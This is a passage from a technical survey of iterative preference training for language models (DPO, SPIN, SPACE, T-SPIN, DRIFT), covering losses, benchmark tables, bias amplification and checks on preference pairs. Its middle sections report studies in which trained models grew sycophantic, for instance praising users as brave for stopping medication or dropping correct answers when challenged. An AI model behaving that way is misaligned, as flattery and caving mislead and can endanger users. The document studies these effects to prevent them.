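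A small beta magnifies the effect of that chance. Suppose there are 100 prompts like the one above. The two answers differ in about 32 of them, and an ordinary random split would have the first answer chosen in 19 pairs and the second in 13. The loss on this sample is lowest at a margin of log(19/13), or 0.38. With beta at 5, reaching this margin raises the first answer's probability only from 0.80 to 0.81. With beta at 1 it rises to 0.85, and with beta at 0.1 to 0.99. This supports Chen and colleagues' decision to raise beta from 0.1 to 5.0 in their last round.

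### Two changed losses

SPACE scores each answer separately. In its standard form, with one own answer for every dataset answer, the loss is

$$\ell\big(r(y_{\text{data}})\big) + \ell\big(-r(y_{\text{own}})\big), \qquad r(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

The first term is small only if the dataset answer has become more likely since the start of the round, and the second only if the model's own answer has become less likely. In the example that opened this section, *r* is −3 for the chosen answer and −20 for the rejected one. DPO's loss fell, but SPACE's would rise from 1.39 to 3.05, almost entirely because the chosen answer became less likely.

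Identical answers also have an effect under this loss. Their two terms are ℓ(*r*) and ℓ(−*r*), whose sum is smallest when *r* is zero, so such a pair discourages the model from changing that answer's probability. Wang and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained round reproduces the dataset's distribution and that later rounds preserve it. SPACE has the same ideal result as SPIN with a beta of 1, but it adds direct control over the level of each probability.

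T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, makes two other changes. It removes the reference model, and it adds *y*<sub>0</sub>, the answer that the starting model gave to the same prompt before any training:

$$\ell\big(\log\pi(y_{\text{data}}) - \log\pi(y_{\text{own}})\big) + \eta\,\ell\big(\log\pi(y_{\text{own}}) - \log\pi(y_0)\big)$$

The weight η is 0 in the first round, when both model-generated answers come from the same model, and 0.1 in later rounds. The second term ranks the current model's answers above the starting model's, so the developers expect it to provide a useful training signal even when the first term no longer does.

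Without a reference model, a pair keeps its full weight until the dataset answer is more likely than the model's own. At the example's starting point of −50 and −40, the weight is above 0.999 instead of 0.5. This addresses the problem Yang and colleagues describe, but not displacement, because T-SPIN's loss also depends only on differences. At −53 and −60, the first term is below 0.001 even though the dataset answer has become less likely.

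T-SPIN also has a theoretical weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. Repeating the derivation for SPIN's best reward without the reference model shows that the first term alone is lowest when π is proportional to π<sub>data</sub>/π<sub>*t*</sub>. If a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the dataset gives the first 0.8, an ideal first round raises the first answer's probability to 0.8. An ideal second round, with the starting model's answers included at a weight of 0.1, would lower it to 0.54. A model that matches the dataset would stay there under ideal SPIN or SPACE training but not under T-SPIN, so any stability T-SPIN shows in practice must come from stopping early.

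### SPIN run again, round by round

Both papers ran SPIN for five rounds alongside their own method, using 50,000 UltraChat dialogues. Each paper averaged scores over ten tests, but not the same ten, so scores can be compared only within a paper.

| Paper and starting model | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SPACE*, Mistral-7B | SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
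| | SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| *SPACE*, Zephyr-7B | SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| | SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |
| *Triplets*, Zephyr-7B | SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| | T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| *Triplets*, Mistral-7B | SPIN | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
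| | T-SPIN | 42.51 | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | 45.02 |

On Zephyr, SPIN peaked in the third round and then slipped, but it stayed above its starting point. On Mistral-7B, it barely improved. That comparison is a little unfair because Mistral-7B is a pretrained model, and Chen and colleagues designed SPIN for models that have already been through SFT.

The results for plain SFT are harder to reconcile with the original paper. Chen and colleagues found that another pass over UltraChat200k lowered Zephyr's average, and they described further SFT as ineffective. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, SFT on all 200,000 examples raised the same model's score from 38.56 to 42.01, above SPIN's best round. SFT on only 50,000 examples reached 40.65, about the same as SPIN after five rounds.

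GSM8K and IFEval account for nearly all of the gain from SFT on the full set. The two papers contradict each other on GSM8K, where further SFT lowered the score by about one point for Chen and colleagues but raised it by sixteen in the later experiment. Differences in prompt format, learning rate or number of passes might explain this. Zephyr's starting score on IFEval was also strangely low, at 2.76 against 23.63 for the pretrained Mistral model it came from. Some of the improvement from both T-SPIN and SFT may therefore come from the model relearning an answer format.

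Developers of rival methods produced all these SPIN scores, and neither paper mentions cutting the learning rate or raising beta in the late rounds, as Chen and colleagues did. The declines after round three are also small, between 0.5 and 1.0 points on Zephyr. On the eight tests that both papers used, their fifth-round SPIN scores differ by about one point on average and by eleven on IFEval, but their third-round scores are identical to two decimal places. The peak in both tables may therefore come from one shared model, which would make it weaker evidence than two separate runs.

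SPACE's and T-SPIN's steady gains are more convincing because they appear with both starting models. They are also evidence against the idea that SPIN stalled because the model had learned all it could from the dataset. With the same 50,000 dialogues, SPACE reached 49.00 on Zephyr, while SPIN peaked at 48.25. The gap is larger on Mistral, almost four points by the last round, which suggests that keeping the probability of dataset answers high matters more when the model hasn't first learned them through SFT.

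T-SPIN's two changes, adding the starting model's answers and dropping the reference model, both seem to help, even though the theory behind them is shaky. In an ablation on Zephyr, the version without the starting model's answers dipped to an average of 39.45 in the second round but reached 41.79 by the fifth, more than a point above SPIN. Adding those answers raised the average to 43.47. A version that kept the reference model did worse than full T-SPIN in every round.

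A simpler fix is to add an SFT term to DPO's loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely kept the chosen answers' probability from falling, although the paper didn't test the same setup without the term. It also cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after a correction for the number of tests.

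## When training strengthens the model's existing biases

DPO changes how often a model shows each of its habits, and small changes can add up over several rounds. Suppose a model opens 40% of its answers by complimenting the user, while the answers in an SFT dataset do so 10% of the time. Training on pairs that each contain one answer from the model and one from the dataset could make the model open with compliments more or less often, depending on which source's answers the developer marks as chosen.

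With the dataset answers chosen, as in SPIN, an ideal round with beta at 1 brings the model down to 10%. With the model's own answers chosen, the general formula for DPO's ideal result gives

$$\text{compliment: } 0.4\times\frac{0.4}{0.1}=1.6,\qquad \text{no compliment: } 0.6\times\frac{0.6}{0.9}=0.4$$

After rescaling, the model compliments the user 80% of the time. If the dataset answers had contained compliments 40% of the time, as the model's original outputs did, both fractions would be 1, and the model would stay at 40% whether the dataset answers or the model's own outputs were chosen.

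The table extends this to other traits and to pairs of two own answers.

| Where the trait occurs | Dataset answer over own answer | Own answer over outside answer | Two own answers, ranked by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in dataset or outside answers | Grows | Stays absent | Stays absent |
| Only in own answers | Shrinks | Grows | Grows if answers with it win more often |
| Equally in both | Stays | Stays | Grows if answers with it win more often |
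| In neither | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect |

SPIN can therefore remove a bad habit that the dataset lacks, but it also teaches the model the dataset's habits, such as the disclaimer in the Southampton answer. It doesn't correct a fault that the model has already learned from the dataset, because both answers have it equally often. When a stronger and a weaker model write the pairs, training strengthens the stronger model's distinctive habits in the student. The student's own peculiarities mostly survive because they appear in neither answer.

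In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how balanced training data affects a model's existing preferences. They used SFT to give eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings, mixing Democrats' and Republicans' majority answers to survey questions in different proportions. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture brought every copy close to neutral, while DPO on an even mixture left each copy's leaning close to what it had been before.

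This fits the formula, because SFT copies the proportions in its data, while DPO starts from the reference model and changes it only according to the preferences in the pairs. Removing a strong leaning with DPO required pairs in which a clear majority of the preferred answers opposed it. In theory, with beta at 0.1, a model with a 99% preference returns to neutral when the opposing answer wins in about 61% of pairs.

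### Own answers as the chosen ones

In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reversed SPIN by using the outputs of the model being trained as the chosen answers. The rejected answers were ChatGPT replies that users had complained about, and the model wrote each chosen answer after reading the complaint and an instruction to do better. For comparison, they ran SPIN with replies that had seemed to satisfy users as the chosen answers. Both methods used about 4,000 examples and started from Qwen 2.5 models already trained on 491 pairs, each made up of a criticised reply and its successful revision.

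| Method | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.11 | 54.93 | 42.06 | 45.78 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 42.86 | 47.16 | 34.09 | 37.28 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 37.86 | 44.04 | 29.00 | 30.91 |
| DRIFT, round 1 | 51.06 | 58.37 | 41.41 | 45.42 |
| DRIFT, round 2 | 51.06 | 57.59 | 41.49 | 43.48 |

WildBench uses difficult requests from real users, and the AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates. SPIN made both models much worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that its fixed set of good replies had become stale. A simpler explanation is that the Qwen models already wrote better answers than the ChatGPT replies in the dataset, so SPIN trained them to prefer worse answers to their own. DRIFT raised the WildBench scores but not the length-controlled win rates.

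In DRIFT, the rejected answers stay fixed while the chosen ones change with the model. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps the chosen and rejected answers from growing more alike. But the difference between them includes every habit that distinguishes Qwen from ChatGPT, good or bad. In the compliment example, a second round against the same rejected answers would raise the compliment rate from 80% to 99%. Real training rounds change a model much less, and two rounds may be too few to show the problem.

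### Repeated training on the newest model's answers

Early evidence that biases can grow came from models that imitated their own output. In *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-2 trained on 1,518 American news articles, divided equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. It then wrote continuations of the articles, the next version trained on those, and so on for ten generations. A classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles right-leaning before this training, 53.7% after training on the balanced articles and 67.6% by the sixth generation, where the share levelled off. The model always wrote its most probable next word, which probably contributed to the rise, because it exaggerates a lean in the same way as sharpening.

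In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) asked whether this happens more generally. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They gave a model one of seven traits, then trained successive versions on their predecessors' output. The traits included superstitious optimism, mystical bliss, sycophancy, misanthropy and a tendency to give reckless financial advice. A model with the optimism trait told a user who was short of time, "Your golden thread will guide you through."

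GPT-4o-mini rated each model's answers to twelve questions on two scales from 1 to 100, one for how strongly they showed the trait and one for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than in the model where they had planted it. They chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the scoring.

Most of the imitation experiments restarted from the initial model in every round, so only the generated texts carried the trait forward. When the models trained on free-form documents, 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait. In the clearest cases, it grew with 30 documents per round and stayed level or faded with 50. Amplification was just as fragile with SFT on chat answers. In one setting, the trait grew with 24 examples in the planting stage but decayed with 26. Larger datasets tended to preserve a trait without strengthening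 it, in some runs for at least twenty rounds.

The growth looked even more accidental when Roe and colleagues repeated the runs that had shown it. When they kept the same planted model but used new random seeds after the planting, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait. When they also planted the trait again, only one of 170 did.

The DPO experiments gave a different result. Each round had three steps.

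1. The latest model wrote the chosen answers.
2. The initial model, from before the planting, wrote the rejected answers to the same kind of prompt.
3. The latest model trained on these pairs and became the starting point for the next round.

Superstitious optimism now grew in every run with 80 or more pairs per round, and reached an extreme level in some. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and reckless advice only slightly. In the early rounds the scores were close to the initial model's, so a developer who checked only then would have seen little reason to stop.

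When each round restarted from the initial model instead, the growth nearly disappeared. Scores still rose only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and they stopped rising after the second round. Higher learning rates mostly made the models incoherent.

A small calculation shows why restarting matters so much. Suppose that 12% of the initial model's answers show a trait, that planting raises this to 27%, and that each round moves the model's log-odds for the trait by half the difference between the chosen and rejected answers.

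| Each round starts from | Rejected answers from | After planting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | Initial model | 27% | 38% | 56% | 80% |
| Latest model | The model before the latest | 27% | 38% | 44% | 47% |
| Initial model | Initial model | 27% | 18% | 15% | 13% |

When training continues from the latest model, each round adds to the existing trait, so even weak training strengthens it. If the rejected answers always come from the initial model, the difference between the chosen and rejected answers also widens, and the steps get larger. A restarted model has to learn the whole difference again in one round, and here it learns only half. With stronger training, it could learn more than the whole difference, and the trait would grow.

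Roe and colleagues also tested the setup in the second row and again found reliable growth. They recommend limiting how many DPO rounds build on one another. However, restarting can undo improvements along with bad habits.

Continuing training from the latest model isn't enough by itself to strengthen its biases. Roe and colleagues tried this with document training, which has no rejected answers, and found no significant amplification. SPIN also continues from the latest model, but it uses that model's answers as the rejected ones, so it trains against the model's distinctive habits.

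### When a stronger trait makes the answers worse

Roe and colleagues found that amplified traits usually came with worse writing, which they regard as a natural protection. After SFT, the most superstitious model wrote almost nothing but lucky emojis. DPO did less visible damage. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, but sentences had become very short by the fourth round. Three of the optimism runs, with small betas and many pairs, lost coherence.

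The protection seems weakest where it is most needed. In the SFT runs that amplified sycophancy, the answers repeated the same forms of praise but stayed fluent. They described users as brave for plans such as stopping their medication, and none included advice against those plans.

The experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. All the DPO runs used a four-billion-parameter model with planted traits, and nearly all used 160 pairs or fewer per round. By rule, the newest model's answer also won every comparison, whereas real users and judges would sometimes prefer the older one. Roe and colleagues chose this rule to imitate users whose tastes drift towards whatever the current model does. They also cite a 2024 paper in which Ren and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, repeated training amplifies a model's initial biases. Ren and colleagues also observed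 this for length in a DPO experiment on the model's own answers.

### A harmless trait that goes with better answers

When both answers come from the same model, a trait can grow even if neither people nor the judge care about it. Suppose half of a model's answers end with a question to the user. If the developer draws two answers at random, both end with a question in a quarter of pairs, neither does in another quarter, and only one does in the remaining half. If the answer with the question wins 70% of these mixed pairs, the shares among chosen and rejected answers are

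$$p_c = 0.25 + 0.5\times 0.7 = 0.60,\qquad p_r = 0.25 + 0.5\times 0.3 = 0.40$$

This can happen even if the judge doesn't like questions, because the model may tend to end with one when it has understood the request. If half of its answers are good, and 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones end with a question, a judge who looks only at quality produces exactly these figures.

Even a model that learns perfectly will then end more of its answers with a question. If it learns to give only good answers, without learning to favor the question itself, 70% of its answers will end with one. In the next round all its answers are good, so the question no longer predicts which answer is preferred, and the percentage stops growing.

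The habit can grow further if the model learns to favour the question itself. Ending with a question may well be easier to learn than understanding the request. If the model learned only this from the pairs, an ideal round of DPO with beta at 0.1 would make it end nearly every answer with a question, good or bad. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that training on preferences can greatly amplify biases that accompany better answers, even when the evaluators don't prefer the biases themselves. The effect is stronger if the judge also favours the trait, as many judges favour length.

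### Sycophancy that appears in neither answer

The last row of the table, for traits found in neither answer, assumes that training affects only the kinds of answers in the pairs. Real models generalise, sometimes far beyond those answers, as with sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied models that give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user objects. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions and eleven objections, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself immediately. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones.

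Olmo 3 7B gave sycophantic answers 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. In about half of its DPO pairs, the chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. The larger Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training on only these pairs gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers gave 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so the difference came from which answer in each pair was marked as chosen.

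Blank and colleagues then repeated the training with fifteen pairs of models from three families. They compared the student's sycophancy with

$$\ln\frac{s_c}{s_r}$$

where *s*<sub>*c*</sub> and *s*<sub>*r*</sub> are the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the chosen and the rejected answers. It has the same form as SPIN's best implicit reward, applied to a single behaviour. The ratio accounted for 76% of the variation between students. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other methods that use rejected answers produced at least as much as DPO.

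Looking through the data wouldn't have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the pairs in the full dataset had conversations of more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just eleven pairs, and the model didn't give up a correct answer in any of them. A language model classified 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected answers as agreeing with the user. When just one of the two answers endorsed a user's false claim, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. The content of the pairs should therefore have discouraged this kind of agreement. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, based on the model's internal activity, didn't reduce sycophancy.

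Model size may also explain the correlation. Larger models in these families were often more sycophantic, so the ratio partly measures the difference in size. Students that learn to act like a larger model may respond more readily to the user's last message, including a demand to change the answer. This would still be a harmful side effect of the pairs, but matching the two models' sycophancy rates, as Blank and colleagues suggest, might not remove it. Their students also had only seven or eight billion parameters, and the test covers one form of sycophancy.

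Pairs from many models, ranked by a judge, raised sycophancy in Olmo 3 less than half as much as the full dataset did. The original DPO data for Tülu 3, made the same way, slightly lowered sycophancy, but replacing its answers with those of the two Qwen models more than doubled it. In the Qwen pairs, the label is again linked to which model wrote the answer, and a check of formatting would miss this.

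Human labels can also favour agreement, though not everywhere. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But many pairs were tied, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), most earlier evidence that preference training increases sycophancy is observational, and it is often unclear whether the learned reward or the training method is responsible. Blank and colleagues' reversed pairs are stronger evidence because only the labels changed, but the pairs came from two outside models. Roe and colleagues didn't include sycophancy in their DPO experiments, so their results only make it plausible that sycophancy grows when DPO is repeated on a model's own answers.

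### Growing confidence

A model is overconfident if it assigns its answers more probability than their accuracy justifies. Expected calibration error measures the gap between probability and accuracy. If a model assigns 90% probability to each answer in a group and 60% of them are right, that group's gap is 30 percentage points. The measure averages these gaps over all groups.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion, review and revise their own answers to exam questions over several rounds. Their calibration error tended to rise, and they became more confident without a matching gain in accuracy. But these rounds used only prompting, and none of the experiments used DPO. SFT on examples of self-correction improved the calibration of Llama 2 but worsened that of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

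Sharpening would have the same effect during training. In Liu and colleagues' survey experiment, which offers some direct evidence, DPO made the models highly confident for every mixture of opinions. But the experiment used opinions rather than facts, and the pairs didn't come from the models' own samples.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds a related bias in instruction-tuned models, which overrate an answer because it is their own. This matters less when a model ranks two of its own answers, since it overrates both, than when a developer keeps only the answers the model scores above a fixed threshold or has it compare its own answers with someone else's.

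### Fewer kinds of answer

Loss of diversity is the best-documented effect of repeatedly training a model on its own answers. In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) trained Mistral-7B for six rounds on preference pairs that ranked its correct solutions to mathematics problems above its incorrect ones. The variety of word sequences in the solutions and the differences in meaning between them both fell from round to round, while accuracy rose by 10 to 12 percentage points on GSM8K and 2 to 4 on MATH.

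The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 50 attempts barely changed. One can read this, as Qin and colleagues do, as a sign that training mainly made existing correct solutions more likely. It also means that the narrowing had not yet caused the model to lose the ability to solve many problems.

The labels don't rank correct solutions against each other, so an ideal DPO round would preserve the relative probabilities of those solutions. The narrowing probably comes from the ways real training departs from this ideal. The squeezing effect could contribute, and so could the SFT term that Qin and colleagues added, which raises the probability of the particular solutions they had sampled.

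Their remedy is to choose varied pairs. They keep solutions from all earlier rounds, discard extreme outliers, and repeatedly add the solution that makes the selected set most diverse. With 50 samples per GSM8K problem, this raised the diversity score of correct solutions from 0.31 to 0.45 for word sequences and from 0.11 to 0.15 for meaning. Accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 71.8% for the usual method. Sampling more solutions without selecting for variety gave lower diversity than sampling ten.

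SFT can also reduce diversity. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that diversity fell over repeated rounds of both SFT and DPO, among correct and incorrect answers alike, though answers varied slightly more in meaning after DPO. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared the stages of Olmo 3's training. The table shows the average change in diversity of meaning over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

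| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Without long reasoning | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The reasoning version had lost so much in SFT, which used solutions from only two models, that DPO had little left to remove. The DPO pairs for both versions came mainly from other models, so these figures don't measure the effect of training a model on its own answers. They do show that the amount DPO removes can vary widely, depending on the data and on what earlier training has left.

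Some of this loss of diversity is desirable, because a model that stops giving wrong answers also becomes less diverse. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they looked only at correct answers. It was 83% on IFEval and 38% on a set of simple programming problems. The effective number of different stories among sixteen samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A language model still preferred the trained models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, so an ordinary comparison of quality would have missed the loss.

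Measures based on individual words can miss it too. The reasoning model's stories used more varied wording than the pretrained model's even as they became more alike in meaning. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) likewise found that a model can be less predictable from word to word and still produce fewer functionally different answers. In their DPO runs, Roe and colleagues found that the number of plausible next words rose as the traits grew, and concluded that the models weren't collapsing into a single kind of answer. But the models may still have been expressing the same few ideas in different words.

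## Building, checking and training on a set of proxy pairs

Many of the faults described so far show up in the pairs, so a developer can find them before training. The most informative check is to have people read a sample. Annotators in the studies of labelling time took between one and seven minutes a pair, so one reader would need about three hours to three working days for 200 pairs.

### Choosing the kind of pair

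The right kind of pair depends on what the model can already do and on how good the available answers are.

| Situation | Pairs that fit | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's answers are better than the model's on most prompts | Dataset answer over own answer | The dataset's mistakes and stock phrases |
| The model can do the task, but not reliably | Two own answers, ranked by a program or a judge | The judge's biases, less varied answers |
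| Other models have a skill that the model lacks | Answers from many models, ranked by a judge | Answers too close in quality |
| No good judge is available | A larger model's answer over a smaller one's, using several pairs of models | Habits found on only one side |

The first row is easy to test. After SFT, the developer samples the model's answers to about 200 prompts and asks people to compare them with the dataset answers, without saying which is which. If people prefer the dataset answer 80% of the time, an answer's source is a fair substitute for a human comparison. If they prefer it only 55% of the time, 45% of the labels would be wrong, and the developer needs another way to choose the preferred answer in each pair.

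Sometimes the way a pair is made determines which answer is preferred, so nobody has to judge it. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes almost 20,000 such pairs for teaching a model to follow exact instructions. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one of its constraints. An answer to the rewritten prompt became the rejected answer to the original, because it breaks the constraint that was relaxed. These pairs clearly raised the score on IFEval and only slightly lowered the average over all tests.

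With judged pairs, the choice among good judges seems to matter little. In *Tulu 3*, five judges gave average scores between 56.6 and 57.3. The difference in quality between the answers matters more. When the *Olmo 3* developers updated an older recipe with a newer judge and stronger models to write the answers, the average was 55.4, against 55.5 with the old data. They suspected that the answers had all become too good to differ much. Making sure that weak models also answered every prompt raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the lowest-scored answer raised it to 57.4. Adding pairs of answers from a large and a small Qwen model raised it to 60.4.

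### SFT, prompts and sampling

SFT should come first, because DPO works poorly when the reference model gives the chosen answers very low probability. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested this on a model for images and text, using pairs from work on a different family of models. Plain DPO converged slowly, and training was steadier when the model first went through SFT on the chosen answers and then served as the reference model. SFT on the chosen answers from weak pairs can make the model worse, so with such pairs the SFT stage needs better answers from elsewhere.

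Keeping some prompts out of SFT and saving them for DPO helps, because a model may nearly reproduce the dataset's answer to a prompt it has trained on. On a new prompt, it makes the mistakes that users would see. In *Tulu 3*, DPO on 100,000 prompts that SFT had not used gave slightly better results than DPO on 100,000 prompts that SFT had used, and the best mixture contained both kinds. The advantage is too small to justify leaving SFT short of data.

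New prompts help more than extra pairs for old ones. When the *Tulu 3* developers expanded 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by recombining answers to the same prompts, the average score stayed about the same and some scores fell slightly. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), which trained a small model to write sonnets, DPO on 325 pairs from only 65 prompts never improved on the SFT model. The best mix of topics is hard to predict. The *Olmo 3* developers found that adding more code prompts lowered their code scores, so they trained on nine mixtures and compared the results.

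The model should generate its own answers at the temperature (how random the samples are) it will have in use. SPIN's theory assumes ordinary samples from the model, and training against answers the model would hardly ever give achieves little. When a judge ranks two of the model's own answers, the temperature also has to be high enough for them to differ. Both answers should be generated with the same settings, because otherwise the settings may reveal which one is preferred.

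### Pairs to remove

Developers can discard some pairs before anyone reads them. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci and colleagues discarded every answer that reached the length limit of 2,048 tokens. If the smaller model reaches the limit more often, a missing ending predicts whether an answer was chosen or rejected. Keeping such answers makes sense when the developer wants to cure endless repetition. *DharmaOCR* (2026) trained small models to read text from images and deliberately kept such answers as rejected answers, unless the same answer was the chosen one in another pair.

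Pairs of near-identical answers, two refusals, or two equally correct solutions should also be removed. Training on these pairs improves the model little and can make the chosen answer less likely. A check for overlapping text finds only the obvious cases, because two refusals can share few words. Requiring a minimum difference in the judge's scores catches more of them.

Prompts that resemble test questions must also be removed, or benchmark scores will overstate any gain. *Olmo 3* removed a prompt if it contained at least half of the eight-token sequences in a test question.

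### Checking the set before training

The developer can then measure how often the chosen answer is longer, and by how much. In about a fifth of the unfiltered *Olmo 3* pairs labelled by model size, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs judged by GPT, it was at least 538 tokens longer. The *Olmo 3* developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn pairs. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but their staff almost always preferred the shorter answers, and the model ended up better after reinforcement learning.

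The next step is to train a classifier on formatting alone, separately for each kind of prompt. Both answers to a prompt should go in the same split, either training or test, as in Curci and colleagues' setup. Accuracy well above 50% means that formatting alone predicts many of the labels.

Then people read a random sample. They should see the two answers in shuffled order, without the label, and have the option of calling a tie. Suppose that a reader agrees with the label in 160 of 200 pairs. The estimate is 80%, with a standard error of

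$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{200}} = 0.028$$

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 5.5 points, so the agreement over the whole set probably lies between 74.5% and 85.5%. With 50 pairs, the margin would be 11 points, which is a reason not to split a small sample among many topics.

Readers make mistakes too. If this reader picks the better answer 90% of the time, and the reader's mistakes are independent of the errors in the labels, 80% agreement with the labels implies that 87.5% of them are right.

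The 40 disagreements may be more informative than the total. Suppose the chosen answer is the longer one in 120 of the pairs, and the reader agrees with 90 of those labels and with 70 of the other 80. Agreement is 75% when the label favours the longer answer and 87.5% when it favours the shorter one, which suggests a bias towards length. But the 12.5-point difference has a margin of error of about 10.6 points, so the developer should read more pairs before acting on it.

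### Random and systematic errors

If 2,000 of 10,000 pairs have wrong labels and the errors are random, 8,000 labels push the model towards the better answer and 2,000 push it away. At the first training step, the average push is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of what clean labels would give. In general, random errors at a rate *e* multiply this average push by 1 − 2*e*. If length is unrelated to quality, the longer answer is chosen in about half of the pairs, so training doesn't favour longer or shorter answers.

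Now suppose that all 2,000 wrong labels favour the longer answer. The correct labels still split evenly, 4,000 to 4,000, so in total the labels favour the longer answer in 6,000 of the 10,000 pairs. A larger set would show the same 60% preference for length.

More data does help against random errors. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, bound the error of a corrected form of DPO by a quantity proportional to

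$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of pairs and *d* the number of parameters in a simplified model. To keep the bound the same, *n* has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*e*)². That means 1.6 times as many pairs at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

Their corrected loss for a pair with reward margin *m* is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m)-e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e} = \ell(m)-\frac{e}{1-2e}\,m$$

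Averaged over random errors, this loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels, and it did better than plain DPO in tests with added noise. However, for a single pair, the right-hand side keeps falling without limit as the margin grows. At an error rate of 20%, a pair's training weight never drops below a third, even if its label is wrong. The errors cancel only across many similar pairs, so training needs to stop early if the network can memorise individual pairs.

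Such corrections can make results worse when the errors aren't random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels in a way that favoured short answers. Once 20% or more were reversed, Dr. DPO, a method built to withstand noise, did worse than plain DPO. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the chance of a wrong label vary from pair to pair. Robust methods may not help when there are few errors. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), they did slightly worse than the baseline at low noise and better at high noise.

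### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

To correct a judge's systematic errors, Xia and colleagues propose debiased DPO (DB-DPO). It measures the errors on a small human-labelled set and subtracts their effect from the loss on a large machine-labelled set.

1. People label *n* pairs, and the judge labels the same pairs.
2. The judge alone labels a much larger set of *N* pairs.
3. On the small set, the developer computes the DPO loss with the judge's labels minus the loss with the human labels.
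4. Training minimises the loss on the large set minus this difference.

Where the judge and the human agree, the difference is zero. Where they disagree, it simplifies, because ℓ(−*m*) − ℓ(*m*) = *m*. The whole loss is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{large set}}\ell(m_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{disagreements}}w_j\,m_j$$

where *m<sub>i</sub>* is the margin in the judge's order and *m<sub>j</sub>* the margin in the human's order. Each disagreement thus adds a steady push towards the human's choice.

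The weight *w<sub>j</sub>* corrects for differences in the kinds of answers the two sets contain. A developer can avoid estimating it by drawing the small set at random from the large one, which makes every weight 1. In a summarization test where the sets differed, estimated weights raised the win rate by only about half a percentage point.

Suppose every pair has a long and a short answer, people have no preference between them, and the judge picks the long one 70% of the time. DPO on the judge's labels gives the long answer a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Replacing a fifth of the labels with human ones lowers the margin only to 0.66, because the other four fifths still come from the judge, while DB-DPO lowers it to zero.

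The correction helped less in the experiments than it does in this ideal case. The table uses the earlier example of a summarization judge biased towards length, again with Claude Haiku's labels in place of human ones. It gives win rates against reference summaries, each with a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

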